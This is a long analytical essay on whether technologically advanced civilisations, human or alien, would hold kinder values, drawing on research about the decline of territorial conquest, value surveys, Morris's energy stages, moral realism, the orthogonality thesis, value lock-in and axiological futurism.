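Many political scientists hold that a norm of territorial integrity, the expectation that states won't redraw borders by force, took hold after 1945. Estimates of how much conquest has declined depend heavily on what researchers count. Mark Zacher found that 27% of territorial conflicts between 1951 and 2000 ended with land changing hands, compared with 67–90% in earlier half-centuries. O'Mahoney reports that this 27% rises to 59% when Dan Altman codes all the cases consistently. Boaz Atzili counted only foreign conquests of a state's homeland and found one between 1974 and 2000.

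Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take whole states had become rare but small seizures had not. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then, they have more often tried a fait accompli, seizing a small area and hoping the owner won't fight. The share of attempts aimed at unpopulated territory rose from 28% before 1980 to 60% afterwards, and the share aimed at undefended territory rose from 31% to 60%. Altman concludes that the risk of war restrains states, and that they haven't lost interest in taking land from others. The shift looks more like a change in circumstances than a change in values.

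Wealth would not necessarily remove the motive for conquest. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, Altman studied 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. He traces many territorial grabs to concerns about image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. Clarke's argument that Earth has no treasure worth the journey would not rule out conquest for reasons like these.

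O'Mahoney sees a deeper change, in which war is no longer an accepted way to settle disputes. In 1742 Frederick II of Prussia beat Austria in battle and gained Silesia by treaty, and the other powers later accepted the result. When Israel captured land from Egypt, Syria and Jordan in 1967, other states refused to recognise the outcome as legal. Where one side had captured territory, fewer than 5% of peace accords before 1919 restored the old borders, compared with more than 90% since 1970.

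Aggressors also try harder to disguise what they are doing. Russia called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" and used referendums to justify its annexations. This is evidence mainly about the values of the audience, since a government wouldn't bother to stage a referendum if nobody minded conquest.

There is some evidence that ordinary citizens mind conquest even when their own country stands to gain. In *Contemplating Conquest*, Cavari, Efrat and Yair surveyed Israelis about the Syrian territory that Israel seized after the Assad regime collapsed in December 2024. Respondents were more willing to support military control of the land than civilian settlement or annexation.

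Studies of territorial conquest also leave out things that a conquered people would care about. Tanisha Fazal, in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths of states but not as territorial conquests, because the United States wanted to topple governments and left the borders alone. An occupation that leaves borders unchanged can still be conquest, as the Overlords' rule is. A world without territorial conquest could still have many interventions like Contact's.

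### Is the norm failing?

Russia's 2022 invasion stands out because it aimed to take an entire country. In a later essay, extracted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal describes the norm against conquest as a crumbling pillar of the post-war order and warns that others may be tempted if Russia keeps Ukrainian land. A research paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment, calling the norm "highly resilient" because most states still accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. Both could be right, since a norm can have wide support and still depend on enforcement.

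Enforcement is now in doubt. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025), an overwhelming number of United Nations members rejected Russia's annexations, but the outrage has faded, and President Trump's talk of acquiring Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal has weakened confidence in American opposition to conquest. *Chasing Yalta* (Fried, 2026) warns that talks between Washington and the Kremlin may lead back to spheres of influence. *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine* (Cecire, 2026) argues that after almost five years of war Russia's demands are "structurally unachievable". If that is right, the war may discourage other would-be conquerors by showing them that conquest fails, without making their values any kinder.

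### What wealth does to values

Surveys of what people care about measure values more directly than a count of wars does. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such surveys to develop modernisation theory, the idea that economic development changes a society's values in a predictable direction. Inglehart started from the idea that people most value what is scarce. Those who grow up hungry or in danger prize security and obedience to the group, while those who take survival for granted care more about freedom and self-expression. Because people form their basic values early in life, a society's values change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

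Welzel argued that wealth and security encourage "emancipative" values, which put individual freedom ahead of obedience, and that these values then encourage democracy. The theory gives Banks some support because it explains how abundance could change what people want as well as what they do.

Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which completed seven waves of interviews between 1981 and 2022 and has reached about 450,000 people in 105 countries. Interviewers ask people how justifiable they consider divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which qualities children should learn, and how much confidence they have in churches. Rich Western countries score especially high on emancipative values.

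It is less clear whether this makes them kinder. Letting people divorce, or love whom they like, prevents much misery. But most of the questions that distinguish emancipative from obedient societies concern how people treat members of their own society, so a nation could score near the top while bombing other countries.

### Richer and further apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries have become less alike in their values. If wealth had the same effect everywhere, they ought to have become more alike as they all grew richer. The study compared national averages in 76 countries on 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in every wave. The averages spread further apart on 27 questions, with the spread growing by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience.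 The divergence has slowed, but it also occurred within a fixed group of 33 countries, so the arrival of new countries in the survey can't explain it.

Two societies can both become more accepting as they grow richer, even as the difference between them widens. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

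A gap like this might be temporary. Suppose two countries both start at 0.2 on such a scale and are heading for 1. The fast one closes 30% of the remaining distance each decade and the slow one closes 10%.

| Years | Fast country | Slow country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

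In the example, the gap widens for about fifty years before it starts to close, and the surveys cover only about forty years. But the example assumes that all countries are heading toward the same values, and some have moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

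Jackson and Medvedev also found that richer European countries had more distinctive values, but found no such link in Asia or Africa. The values of neighbouring countries have grown more alike, and countries that share a religion tend to have similar values even after allowing for differences in wealth. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* similarly challenges the assumption that modernisation erases cultural differences. These findings suggest considerable path dependence. Inglehart and Welzel also expected religious and imperial traditions to have a lasting influence, so this is a bigger problem for simple versions of modernisation theory than for theirs.

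### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Forty years of surveys cover a tiny part of human history. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris covers the period from before the first farms to the present, and argues that the way a society captures energy shapes its values.

| Main source of energy | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Mostly hostile | Most tolerant |
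| Farming | Mostly accepting | Less tolerant |
| Fossil fuels | More hostile again | Least tolerant |

Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book, explains how this is supposed to work. Foragers can't accumulate much because they keep moving, and they can walk away from a bully. Farmers have to stay put and divide up the work, so the richest and militarily strongest farming societies were those whose people accepted hierarchy. Fossil fuels then gave an advantage to societies that rewarded individual initiative. At each stage, societies with unsuitable values lost out to the rest. Morris, quoted in Pitetti's (2017) *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, writes that "each age gets the thought it needs". This is a process of selection, which doesn't require anyone to have reasoned their way to their values.

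The farming stage is evidence against the idea that technology makes people kinder. Farmers had better technology than foragers, but they were much more willing to accept kings, slavery and the rule of men over women. Someone making a forecast in 1700 could have cited thousands of years of evidence that hierarchy grows with technology. Morris expects values to change direction again, because he thinks the current energy revolution will probably mean that our most cherished values are no longer useful.

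Ranalli admires the book but thinks it overstates the role of energy. Morris leaves out herders, whose warriors conquered and ruled farming peoples from Egypt to China. As a result, many farming societies had rulers who were far fonder of violence than the farmers were. Slavery was neither necessary to farming nor universal among farmers. Merchant cities such as Athens and Venice were relatively egalitarian long before fossil fuels, and Ranalli thinks this was because trade gives individuals room for initiative and social mobility.

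Ranalli thinks energy affects values through how people organise work and political power. He suggests that nuclear power would strengthen a state run by technical experts, while small-scale renewables might spread political power more widely. Cockell's oxygen plants could likewise concentrate or spread political power. If Ranalli is right, someone forecasting a civilisation's values would need to know how it distributes its energy as well as how much it has.

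### Better tools for empire and slaughter

Technology helped conquest spread for more than a century before conquest declined. The historian Daniel Headrick describes in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) how steamships carried European troops up rivers, quinine kept them alive in malarial regions and modern guns let small forces beat large ones. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and about 84% in 1914.

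Morris's fossil-fuel values first appeared in these same societies. Britain's parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, but Britain kept acquiring colonies for decades afterwards. European governments spoke of law and order among themselves while dominating other peoples in the name of civilisation. Anyone who compared technology with conquest in 1900 would have seen both rising, and might reasonably have expected starfaring humans to conquer more than any society before them.

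Animals have fared even worse under industrial technology. By 2025 people were killing over 70 billion land animals a year, more than eight for every human, most of them raised on factory farms. Selective breeding, antibiotics and automated feeding made it practical to keep huge numbers of animals crowded indoors. For each person killed by organised violence that year, the meat industry killed about 286,000 animals. Whether humanity has become kinder overall therefore depends a great deal on how much animals count morally.

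Optimists can point out that many of the same countries have banned dogfighting and punish cruelty to pets. Most shoppers want cheap meat and never see the farms, so people may kill so many animals out of convenience more than callousness. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than chicken, the killing could fall sharply without anyone caring more about chickens. But this offers little reassurance that alien visitors would be gentle, because a far older civilisation might find humans useful too.

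### How many cases is this?

All this evidence comes from one species. Suppose we start with no idea what share of intelligent species become kinder, and treat every share from none to all as equally likely. One clear case of a species that became kinder would raise the share we expect from a half to two-thirds, but humanity isn't a clear case.

Adding more countries does little to help, because they copy and coerce one another. If *n* countries have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 76 countries and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Jackson and Medvedev adjusted for the influence of neighbours when they tested for divergence, but no adjustment to data from human countries can show how values change in non-human societies.

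Morris's stages also differ in how many independent cases they offer. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming separately, and large farming states on both sides of the Atlantic developed kings, priests and steep hierarchies without any contact with each other. This is the best evidence in the human record that similar circumstances produce similar values. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread by imitation and force, so the kinder values of the industrial stage are weaker evidence of convergence than the hierarchies of the farming states.

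We also judge past values by our own, which biases the comparison. Most people who lived between the beginning of farming and the nineteenth century thought hierarchy was natural, and many of them would see our values as a decline. Even random drift would look like progress to the most recent generation. If values took one random step in either direction each century, values from nine centuries ago would typically be about three steps from ours and those from one century ago only one, so history would seem to have been moving towards our values all along.

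We can partly avoid this problem by considering what the victims wanted. A medieval peasant and a modern office worker would both rather not be murdered, and enslaved people ran away from their owners in every age that had slavery. By that standard, the fall in homicide and the end of legal slavery are improvements whatever the judge's own values are. The standard is less useful for disputes about religion or obedience, where people sincerely want different things. How strongly such improvements point to future moral agreement depends on why people changed their minds.

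### Extending the trend to technological maturity

The historical record suggests that human values have become kinder in only some respects. Life inside many societies has become less violent, and people in the richest Western countries have become more tolerant. The treatment of outsiders has improved less reliably, and farm animals have fared much worse. To predict that even the improvements would continue to technological maturity, we would need to know what caused them and whether those causes would still operate.

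Some of these mechanisms might not persist in an advanced civilisation. If open societies prosper because modern economies need the initiative of ordinary people, the advantage could disappear once machines do the work, as they do in the Culture. If states avoid conquest because war is dangerous, they have no such reason to spare a people who can't fight back. If they avoid it because other governments would refuse to recognise their gains, a civilisation with no neighbours wouldn't face that obstacle. Inglehart's mechanism looks more durable, since a mature civilisation could make all its citizens secure. But it works through childhood experience, and a society that designed its members' preferences could override it.

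Maturity is also far outside the range of the data. The move from foraging to a modern industrial economy raised energy use per person less than a hundredfold. If the Culture's thirty trillion people shared the output of one Sun-like star, each would have more than five billion times the energy the average person uses now. Even if energy use and values were perfectly related across human history, we could infer very little from that about people with so much energy.

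Human history is a better guide to societies only a few centuries past their first space settlements, because they might still have children, governments and rivals much like ours. It suggests that they would have less murder at home than most past societies, that they would still disagree about how to live, and that their treatment of strangers would depend a good deal on whether the strangers could defend themselves.

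## Would wiser minds come to share the same values?

Careful reasoners on any planet would presumably find the same prime numbers. If morality is like mathematics in this way, civilisations with nothing else in common might come to agree about right and wrong, and we could predict their values without knowing their histories.

Banks expected convergence, but for a different reason. The people of his Culture generally think questions such as "What is the meaning of life?" are meaningless, because an answer would need a moral framework beyond the only one we can comprehend without superstition. He concluded that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not", and thought this applied equally to the Culture's AIs and its people.

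Minds that make their own meanings may make different ones, so the convergence Banks predicts has to come from the conditions that space-dwellers share. In a small example from his essay, people in the Culture can change sex over about a year. If their society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose to belong to it, and Banks thinks pressure for change would build until the sexes were treated equally and equal in number. This could happen without anyone discovering that equality is right, and the same technology should have the same effect on another planet. But it would do little for equality in a society where only the powerful could use it.

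Clarke took the possibility of moral discovery more seriously. In his 1968 essay, he listed "Are good and evil man-made concepts?" among the questions we might ask other civilisations, and warned that we might not like some of the answers. But when he later linked high intelligence to higher morals, he relied on his argument about self-destruction. If survival is the only test, wise species could still disagree about values that don't affect their survival. Fuller agreement would require moral questions to have correct answers.

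### Is there a moral truth to find?

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which are true whatever anyone thinks. Realism alone doesn't imply that wiser minds would come to share the same values, because they would also have to be able to find these facts.

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that humanity has been discovering moral truths for centuries. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He supplements Pinker's figures on violence with evidence about attitudes. Aristotle treated the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting. Medieval governments could execute people for stealing cabbages. In 1804 the sitting vice president of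 the United States, Aaron Burr, killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards.

Sceptics say that moral beliefs come from emotions, culture and genes, none of which tends to lead us to objective facts. Huemer replies that this can't explain why values have moved so widely in a liberal direction. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people have slowly come to see this, through the same sort of reasoning that gives them mathematical knowledge. But he accepts that a society may need centuries to accumulate moral wisdom, and that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs count as knowledge.

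The same drift could have other causes, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests several. The drift may be a single trend that could easily have gone another way, for instance if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may do better in industrial economies. Countries may also conform to one another for the sake of trade and peace, and pressure to conform can change sincere beliefs. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

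Even if the drift were twice as likely under realism as under antirealism, someone who began with 50% confidence in realism should raise it only to 67%. Huemer's explanation also has to account for the thousands of years in which farming societies accepted kings and slavery. A realist can reply that mathematics also stood still for long periods, but if people can miss a truth for that long, we can't use its existence to predict when a civilisation will act on it.

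A more modest argument for agreement doesn't depend on moral facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Huemer describes how investigators tortured suspected witches to make them name others. Anyone who stops believing in witches loses that reason for torture, whatever their values. A mature civilisation would have far fewer false beliefs and make fewer logical errors, so it should give up cruelties that depend on such mistakes. It might keep other cruelties, because a raider who knows exactly how much his victims will suffer, and doesn't mind, has made no mistake about the facts.

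### Can a brilliant mind have a terrible goal?

The raider is a small example of the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A mind that wanted only to count grains of sand could be superb at physics, because physics would help it reach more sand.

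If the thesis is true, we can't infer that visitors are kind just because they are clever. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common each sort would be. Evolution might produce very few sand-counters, since a species that didn't care about food or offspring would die out. A commenter on one of Buhler's essays suggested that the thesis is almost certainly false of natural selection but true of some methods of training machines. So when we make a forecast about starfaring civilisations, we need to state where their minds come from.

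The thesis is also compatible with moral realism. A mind could know what is right and not care, much as a person can know the rules of chess and have no wish to play. Some philosophers would object that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. Even if they are right, a machine might plan brilliantly without forming moral beliefs.

### Agreement that changes what people do

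Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard by requiring moral convergence to be widespread, accurate and motivating. Most people with power must come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. A civilisation could fall short if its people agreed on a mistaken view, or if they agreed on the truth but ignored it.

The motivation they have in mind is unusual. People must want to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something they now find odd. Someone who works hard against poverty and believes that this is the best thing to do doesn't qualify if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else matters more. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

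Nearly everybody agrees that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may reflect shared means more than shared ends. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values only the satisfaction of desires both need a healthy body, so they can support the same hospital. With enough technology, each could pursue their own goal directly. The first might become a being in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second might consider that worse than an ordinary life. They could agree for a long time on what to improve, beginning with curable diseases and extreme poverty, before one person's ideal ruled out the other's.

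Past moral progress also depended heavily on protest by the people it helped. Chickens can't protest, and a civilisation could design digital minds that never complain about their work, whether or not it is good for them. The inhabitants of a distant planet with no radio would likewise have little means of protest if a stronger civilisation wanted their world.

### Do people who think longer end up closer together?

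Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humans may seem to agree about values because we have done so little moral reflection. They compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres in any direction, the two will still be near each other, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will separate them widely. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles.

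In a footnote, MacAskill models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's values grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. People who could redesign their own minds might take much bigger steps.

In the model, nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. A realist would dispute that assumption, so the comparison below adds a weak attraction. Before each random step, each walker moves 1% of its remaining distance towards a common destination.

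| Steps taken | Typical distance apart, no common destination | Typical distance apart, weak attraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 steps | 9 steps |
| 10,000 | 141 steps | 10 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 steps | 10 steps |

A very slight pull is enough to stop the walkers from drifting ever further apart. So the walker analogy is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it can't show whether reflection leads towards particular values.

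If moral realism is true, the moral truth may draw people's beliefs towards it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely in that case, but they expect the correct view to strike most people as weird, even alien. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act, people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't always motivate, people may accept the truth and do nothing, just as many people now think they ought to give but don't. Superintelligent advisers might not help, because future rulers could choose ones who broadly share their outlook, as politicians do today. Much of this depends on the truth being strange. If it is mainly that suffering is bad, most people would have to change their views less.

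If moral realism is false, the best available standard may be what each person would want after ideal reflection, and people could differ on many of the choices this involves. Two people who agree completely that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had, and about what sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently. They also have to choose how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument.

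For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common middle position that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think the preferences humans share are too vague to lead us all to the same precise goal. If we do all reach one, the cause is more likely to be something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for one view, which would draw other reasoning beings to it too. Anyone confident that reflection will lead humanity to converge on precise ideals should therefore be more hopeful that aliens would converge on them too.

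### Bargains instead of agreement

Wealth might make people more generous without changing their values. Most selfish wants are easy to satisfy, so even a slight wish to do good might decide how a very rich person spent the rest. But some selfish wants have no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want galaxies as collector's items, like Clarke's collector of solar systems, or more and more shrines to themselves. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. But MacAskill estimates that they give away perhaps 20–50% of what they spend rather than reinvest, so the 6% figure is only weak evidence that wealth fails to make people generous.

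People who disagree about values can still trade. If one group wants a comfortable, familiar society and another wants as many happy lives as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this kind of trade the most likely route to a very good future, and it could work even if only a small minority had the right values.

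Trade works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with their own favourite experience have little to offer each other. People with similar outlooks may even find it harder to trade than people with different ones. Two believers who both think worship matters most but worship different gods would probably gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

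Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover handed over resources. Threats work better on people who care more, and decent people may be less willing to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this problem could destroy much of the future's value, though they admit they haven't studied it closely.

Trade is encouraging for peace between civilisations because two sides can agree on a border without sharing values. A weak species has less to bargain with, but others might bargain on its behalf. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better, provided this was cheap. A minority who cared about young species might pay for the protection of inhabited planets in the same way.

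### What does 5–10% measure?

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill's best guess is that the future's expected value is 5–10% of that of the "best feasible future", assuming humanity avoids extinction and similar catastrophes in the near term. He had earlier put it below 1%. The best feasible future is one that goes better than all but one in 10,000 of the possibilities.

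An expected value is an average over possible futures. A value of 5% could come from a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of a worthless one, or from the certainty of a future 5% as valuable as the best. The estimate therefore does not measure the chance that people will turn out to be kind. On a view that values every happy life equally, a peaceful society without poverty or cruelty could score far below 5% if it filled one galaxy when it could have filled billions.

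MacAskill could therefore be right about how much value we are likely to miss while Banks and Clarke are right about conquest. A rule against seizing inhabited worlds is much easier to agree on than the best use of the universe, because people with very different aims can all want to be safe from invasion. But such an agreement also rests partly on shared means, so it appeals least to a civilisation with nothing to fear.

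### When values stop changing

Even if long reflection would lead every civilisation to the same values, some might stop before reaching them. MacAskill discusses this possibility in a companion essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Until now, societies have kept changing as rulers died, children disagreed with their parents and inventions upset the established order. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball bounces unpredictably but always comes to rest in a slot.

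A technologically mature society could remove most of these sources of change. Its rulers might live indefinitely. To preserve a constitution, they could train an AI to understand and enforce it, put the AI in control of the police and army, and store copies of the AI in several places. They could also occasionally reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill says this would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution meant.

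Values can become locked in without a dictator. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. Parents might design their children to share the morality of the day, and if moral progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh, it could end without anyone intending it. On the definition MacAskill adopts, lock-in has happened once powerful people hold a much narrower range of values than they might have and are very unlikely to move outside it. Lock-in can preserve good values as well as bad ones. If a society locked in respect for strangers early, its neighbours could rely on that respect for a very long time.

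Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever" is the wrong word, because even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for ages would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word, but a billion years of one set of values would still be very strong path dependence, and the aliens might have fixed their own values long before then.

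If a civilisation locked in its values, we could forecast its behaviour far ahead once we knew what they were. But we couldn't work out those values from its age or technology, so civilisations in general would be harder to predict.

### Would moral truth help a civilisation compete?

Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, argues that the truth about morality, if there is one, will have little influence on the future. To have much influence, the truth must exist and be possible to find. A civilisation must then settle on what it believes is the truth, accept it however strange it seems, be right about it, succeed in acting on it and never drift away from it. If each of these seven conditions had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 48%, or about 8% if each had a 70% chance.

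The conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a civilisation wise enough to find the truth would probably also be good at applying it. One of Buhler's readers objected, more persuasively, that people can fail to meet several of these conditions and still be influenced by moral facts. For example, a civilisation could see that it shouldn't enslave its neighbours without having a perfect ethical theory.

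Buhler also argues that competition could select against true moral beliefs. Suppose Denmark wants to do what is truly best in space, while France wants only to occupy as much of it as possible. The Danes have to use some of their resources to make sure their colonies pursue that goal. The French can put everything into spreading and weapons, so they end up with more space. If true moral beliefs are no more useful in a race than false ones, selection for expansion will favour other values. Shulman points out that benevolent colonists can spread first and do good later. This reduces the French advantage, but true moral beliefs still wouldn't help the Danes compete.

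The best reply came from Wei Dai, who suggested in the comments on Buhler's essay that a civilisation might be unable to become truly powerful without doing philosophy and being generally motivated by the results. Philosophy helped to produce logic and science, which helped the West to dominate the Earth. If the same habits of thought also uncover moral truths, the civilisations that find them may be the ones that win.

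Buhler hadn't seriously considered this and gave it some weight, but replied that power can't help anyone find a moral truth that doesn't exist or that no mind could recognise. Another reader pointed out that Western domination involved genocide and colonisation, and that science aided it with better ships and firearms. So a civilisation can follow arguments a long way in physics while ignoring them in ethics. Dai, who said he was very uncertain, would need some reason why it couldn't do this indefinitely. One possible reason is that people who learn to question old beliefs about the stars may start to question old beliefs about kings. But a ruler who could design his subjects might make them curious only about the stars.

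### Do civilisations grow up?

The futurist John Smart expects civilisations to become more ethical in roughly the way that organisms mature. In an essay for Centauri Dreams, he distinguishes evolution, which is experimental and tends to produce variety, from development, which tends to produce the same result each time. He sees children as less predictable than old people, whose routines an observer could learn in a few days. Smart thinks civilisations everywhere may pass through similar stages, and that the ethics and empathy holding a society together grow as its networks become more complex. He also expects advanced minds to move into ever smaller and denser forms instead of spreading among the stars. He acknowledges that there is little science to prove or disprove these beliefs.

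A reader called Alex objected that culture matters more than development, because people who grow up in different societies hold very different beliefs. Smart answered that culture adds variety to a common plan, and that elders in every society become set in their ways. His answer may work for people, but it doesn't show that civilisations also have a common plan.

A tadpole turns into a frog because its ancestors did the same over an enormous number of generations. Tadpoles that developed badly left few or no offspring, so the instructions that remain are ones that work. We know of no similar line of civilisations that passed on instructions for growing up while the failures died out. As far as we know, ours is the first on Earth to reach space, so it can't have inherited a plan for what comes next.

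Smart gets round this by supposing that the universe itself reproduces, as some cosmologists have speculated. Selection among universes might then have shaped how civilisations develop inside them. But nobody has observed a universe reproducing. Even if universes do reproduce, selection would favour whatever helped them make more universes, so kindness would spread only if kind civilisations were better at helping them do so.

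Maturity doesn't imply goodness either. An adult tiger is more predictable than a cub but much more dangerous. Smart also includes decline and death among the stages of development, so the full analogy with organisms would imply that civilisations decay after they mature.

If civilisations that had never met went through the same moral stages, that would be good evidence for Smart's view. The closest case on Earth is that early farming states independently developed steep hierarchies. This looks a little like a shared stage of growth, but it was a harsh one for the people at the bottom.

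## How can a forecast of future values be tested?

Most forecasts of values are as hard to prove or disprove as John Smart's idea that civilisations mature. In *Predicting what future people value* (2023), Jim Buhler proposed a research agenda on what best predicts people's values, whether values will change more slowly in future, and how a global catastrophe would affect them. When a reader asked what the field had achieved, Buhler pointed to arguments such as Hanson's about colonists, but conceded that he couldn't call them "successful predictions".

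John Danaher (2021), in *Axiological Futurism*, made the fullest proposal for studying such questions. His programme has a descriptive version, about how axiologies (systems of values) are likely to change, and a normative version, about how they should. *Future of Values. Some reflections*, a 2021 reply, objects that these are hard to separate, because people's beliefs about how values should change help determine how they will. A society could even bring about a moral catastrophe while changing its values so that it approved of the result, so our descendants' belief that their values are better than ours won't show that they are right.

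### Danaher's map of possible values

In Danaher's scheme, an axiology specifies what is good or bad, whose interests count, how to rank these things, and whether to maximise what is good or protect it. It changes when people add or drop a value, start or stop counting a group's interests, or alter the ranking. He thinks new ideas and new material conditions usually cause these changes together.

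Danaher suggests mapping the possibilities by breaking values into dimensions. For example, freedom can mean that nobody interferes with you or that nobody could, and it can cover all interference or only the unjustified kind, which gives four versions. Humans under Clarke's Overlords have more freedom from actual interference than from possible interference. Danaher would use history, comparisons between cultures, psychological experiments and computer models to find out what causes values to change. He would also have people from different disciplines produce ideas, criticise one another's and then agree on a joint result, because lone authors tend to have "their own axes to grind".

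One problem is the number of possible moral systems. In Vilaça and Karasinski's *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (2023), Danaher describes an attempt to count them that started from seven kinds of cooperation and arrived at just over 2,000, and many more when the kinds were combined in different ways. He suggests using institutions to narrow the range. For example, some changes in values may come more easily in Ireland, where a simple majority of voters can amend the constitution, than in the United States, where the constitution is very hard to change.

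Danaher's own map is a triangle with an imaginary society at each corner. One relies on the intelligence of individuals and would prize freedom and responsibility. Another relies on the intelligence of groups and would prize solidarity and common ownership. The third relies on the intelligence of machines and would prize leisure, play and abundance. Real societies fall between these corners.

Danaher suggests the Culture as a possible example of the machine corner. The Minds do the important work, and many citizens fill their time with games. But the Culture also has the solidarity of the group corner and the personal freedom of the individual one, so it could go almost anywhere in the triangle. The triangle also leaves out how a society treats outsiders, so a machine-run society that raided its neighbours would belong at the same corner as a peaceful one.

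Danaher told his interviewers that he wasn't convinced the model was correct. The TSElosophers (2022), a reading group in Turku, Finland, supported his project but thought he had described the methods in too little detail. One member doubted that forms of intelligence matter so much, and the group worried that contrasting individuals with collectives was a Western distinction.

Danaher says he aims to plan for different scenarios rather than make precise predictions. That is sensible, but a set of scenarios that covers every outcome can't be wrong. To test it, researchers need to know which outcomes it excludes.

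### Which possibilities are realistic?

In *Future value change*, Jeroen Hopster (2022) argues that a realistic possibility must fit what we know and have some positive evidence behind it, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. He takes from Danaher the example of a future in which people recognise only one good, the pleasure of scratching their knees. This future is logically possible but unrealistic, because nothing supports it.

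To find realistic possibilities, Hopster suggests looking for practices that might gain or lose moral importance, as birth outside marriage lost it in England. He also suggests asking what problems societies will face, because moral rules often develop in response to problems of living together. Researchers could also study what keeps values stable, and whether signs such as moral disagreement reliably come before a change. He thinks Danaher relies too much on philosophers' existing lists of goods, because these can miss new values such as sustainability, which people clearly articulated only in the late twentieth century.

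Galactic conquest passes Hopster's test easily, because empires provide many smaller-scale precedents. Banks's free habitats have a plausible mechanism, and so do Cockell's tyrannical ones. The test therefore excludes some fantasies but doesn't show which of these futures is most likely.

Hopster would have people who plan for changes in values start with the most harmful ones and then check whether those are realistic, rather than try to rank them all. He draws on climate planning, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change once called the collapse of a major Atlantic current this century "highly unlikely", yet he would still treat it as a realistic danger. Starting with the worst cases is a good way to prepare for trouble, but it gives a biased sample of possible futures and can't show how likely a decent one is.

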